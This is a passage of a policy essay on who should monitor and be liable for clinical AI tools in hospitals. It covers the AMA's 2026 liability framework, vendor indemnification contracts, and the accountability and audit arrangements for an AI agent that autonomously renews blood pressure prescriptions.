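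Shortages of time and data are bigger problems. The officer is responsible for the safety of ordinary software as well as AI, so in a hospital with dozens of systems, the paperwork alone could take all week. A hazard log can list "summary omits an allergy" without anyone knowing how often it happens. Many hospitals may also lack the skills to assess such risks, as HSSIB found with electronic prescribing.

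The two models would work well together. The clinical safety officer could lead the governance team for the riskiest tools, while each deployment team supplied the measurements. A hospital should also give the officer written authority to pause a tool. Having to persuade the project's sponsor first would limit the officer's independence and could delay an urgent pause, especially at night.

American hospitals have no general legal duty to appoint such an officer, but they are free to do so. A hospital could give the role to a doctor or pharmacist who already works on patient safety and set aside a day a week for it.

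### The American Medical Association's framework

Owning the monitoring is different from being liable, which means having to pay when a patient is injured, but the two affect each other. A supplier that expects to pay for its AI scribe's errors has much more reason to look for them than one whose contracts pass the cost to customers.

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for liability in clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it gives doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to be the safeguard against harm from these tools, since much of how companies build them and organisations introduce them is beyond doctors' control. The framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations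 should use and govern clinical AI (Muoio 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Two weeks earlier the AMA had also released a governance framework for AI agents (Gleeson 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

In November the AMA called for laws along these lines. Bettelheim sets out what it wants for each party:

| Party | What the AMA wants |
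|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended |
| AI companies | A legal duty to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data |
| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product |

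The AMA represents doctors and has wanted for years to limit their liability for AI. In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024), it supported a ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but "strongly opposed" new liability for the physicians who use them. A sceptic could see the framework as the latest step in that effort.

The argument about control is still a good one. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, said in an earlier interview with TechNation that the party best placed to answer for a problem is often the developer, the vendor, the implementer or whoever bought the technology. In the case of the missing allergy, the vendor shortened the scribe's summaries and nobody told the doctor. Making the doctor pay for the resulting injury would do little to stop the vendor from releasing another untested update.

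It is less clear what "as intended" would mean in court. A scribe's vendor will probably instruct doctors to read every draft. The vendor could then argue that a doctor who skimmed one at the end of a full clinic had not used the product as intended. If that argument succeeded, doctors would lose the protection in the situation where they most need it. General-purpose chat tools are a harder case because their makers do not sell them for writing visit notes.

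The AMA's focus on required use raises a similar problem. A law that covered only written requirements would not apply to a clinic that lets every doctor refuse the scribe but books appointments so close together that nobody can finish the day without it.

Protecting doctors from liability could also make them less careful, which is a reason to keep them liable for errors any competent doctor would have caught, such as a note about the wrong patient. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that even careful doctors miss many AI errors, so the risk of carelessness is a weak reason to keep the whole burden on them.

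### Contracts that move the blame

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A vendor could use one to make a clinic pay the vendor's legal costs if a patient sued them both over a missing allergy, even if the clinic's doctors had never seen the contract.

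The clause can instead require the vendor to cover the clinic. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that AI vendors may resist making such broad promises, and a practice with three doctors has little power to insist on them.

Contract terms can decide whether a developer is liable. In an Alabama wrongful death lawsuit that Bettelheim describes, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities was not held liable because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. This is only one case, and courts may be moving in the other direction. Martin Hilbert, who studies digital information and algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

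Some of the pressure on vendors may come from their customers. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that careful clinicians will eventually read the terms and lose trust in a company that puts all the risk of its model's mistakes on them. It recommends clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification. This pressure might work on a company that sells to individual doctors, but it is less likely to work when a hospital's purchasing department signs the contract and the doctors use whatever it buys.

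### What developers and hospitals want

Developers and hospitals have given their views on who should do the monitoring mainly in the debate over FDA rules. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also wants the agency to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, according to Bettelheim.

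AdvaMed is right that how much monitoring a tool gets should depend on its risk. Watching a tool that rewords leaflets as closely as one that detects sepsis would waste money. But this doesn't settle who should do the monitoring. Device rules can't settle that either for most scribes and chat tools, which are not devices.

Hospitals' preference for monitoring by vendors has a similar limit. Hospital staff can compare 50 of an AI scribe's notes with their recordings without access to its inner workings. Vendors should have to test each version, disclose the results and warn every customer about faults. But only hospitals can find out what happened to their own patients, so they should be required to do it.

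Liability can also discourage people from looking for errors. If a hospital's audit finds 40 missing allergies, a lawyer may use the results against the hospital. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider safe harbours, meaning legal protection for organisations that share information about AI safety. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the audit but still let patients sue over the injury.

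### When no clinician signs

The developer in the Alabama case could point to a doctor who made the final decision. If an AI agent autonomously renews a blood pressure drug that harms a woman's pregnancy, its developer has no such doctor to point to.

In June 2026, AMA members adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. But retinal screening software already works without a clinician's review, and Utah plans to let AI renew prescriptions the same way. Someone has to be responsible for these tools while doctors debate whether they should exist.

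The duty to monitor should pass to whoever authorised the tool to operate autonomously. That person judged the evidence good enough to stop checking each case and accepted the remaining risk on patients' behalf. They can also require audits and bring back the reviewers. A doctor on call has no authority to do these things and does not know the patient.

Joyce and colleagues accept that people may not need to check every output of an AI agent if strict risk thresholds trigger human intervention. But somebody has to choose those thresholds. If the agent passes a case to a doctor only when the patient reports a symptom, whoever approved that rule should have to explain what happens to patients who don't report one.

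The authoriser is not responsible for every failure. If a supplier secretly changes the model and the new version ignores pregnancy, the supplier is at fault. The authoriser is responsible only for whether the hospital had tests that would have detected the change and a contract that required the supplier to give notice of it. Where a state has waived its rules for a pilot, the state should answer for allowing the pilot and the company for running the service.

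In practice, a committee usually authorises the tool. The strongest objection is that if a committee approves the tool, IT runs it, the safety department investigates and the supplier maintains it, this shared ownership leaves nobody responsible for it.

VA's experience supports the objection. Even adding AI to the incident system's list of causes required two organisations to agree, and each body could point to another that was partly responsible.

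But making one person responsible has problems too. That person is unlikely to understand both blood pressure drugs and software logs, and will sometimes be on holiday. They would also be judging the safety of a tool they run themselves.

Several people can share the monitoring, but each task should have one owner. A chief executive could test this by asking whom to phone if the monthly audit did not happen. If the answer is "the committee", or two people who each thought the other was doing it, the audit has no owner. The executive who signed the authorisation should be responsible for the whole arrangement, including any task that was overlooked when the work was assigned. A committee can advise, but every decision to approve autonomous operation should have one person's name on it.

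### Responsibilities for one autonomous tool

Suppose a health system lets an AI agent renew blood pressure prescriptions without a doctor checking each one. The table shows who could handle each monitoring task in that system and in a small hospital that wants to use the same agent.

| Task | Large health system | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | The clinical owner, a primary care doctor, is responsible for the monthly audit. The technical owner supplies the logs and checks for updates | A pharmacist audits a sample each month, using logs that the contract requires the supplier to provide |
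| Investigates | The head of patient safety, with an AI specialist from outside the deployment team | The quality manager, with a reviewer from another hospital or a patient safety organisation |
| Can stop it | Either owner, the head of patient safety or the doctor on call, at any hour. Only the AI governance body can restart it | The pharmacist, the quality manager or the doctor on duty. Only the chief executive can restart it, after reading the quality manager's findings |
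| Reports outside | The head of patient safety informs the supplier, the patient safety organisation and, if the agent is a device, the FDA where the rules require it | The quality manager does the same |
| Answers to the board | The chief medical officer, who authorised autonomous operation | The chief medical officer, who authorised autonomous operation |

Several people can stop the agent, but restarting it is harder, because a mistaken restart can do more harm than an unnecessary stop. If the doctor on call stops it unnecessarily on a Friday night, doctors have to review a weekend's worth of renewals. If the people who depend on the agent can restart it before anyone has found the fault, more patients may get the wrong drug.

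If the large system handles 20,000 renewals a year and clinicians audit 10% of them at five minutes each, the audits would take about 167 hours a year, or just over three hours a week. Reviewing every renewal would take nearly 1,700 hours, so auditing a sample saves about 1,500 hours of clinicians' time a year. That saving is more than enough to pay for an AI specialist to help with investigations.

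The calculation is very different for a small hospital with 1,000 renewals a year. Doctors could check all of them in about 83 hours. A 10% audit would take about eight hours, so replacing full review with the audit would save 75 hours a year, or roughly an hour and a half a week. The hospital would have to use that time for the quality manager's investigations, the outside reviewer and the staff needed to take over if the agent stopped. It would also learn less from its audit, because finding no serious errors in 100 audited renewals over a year would still be consistent with a serious error rate of 3%.

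A small hospital could improve on this by pooling its audits with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the agent. Until it can do that and put a name in every row of the table, it would do better to have a doctor keep checking each renewal.
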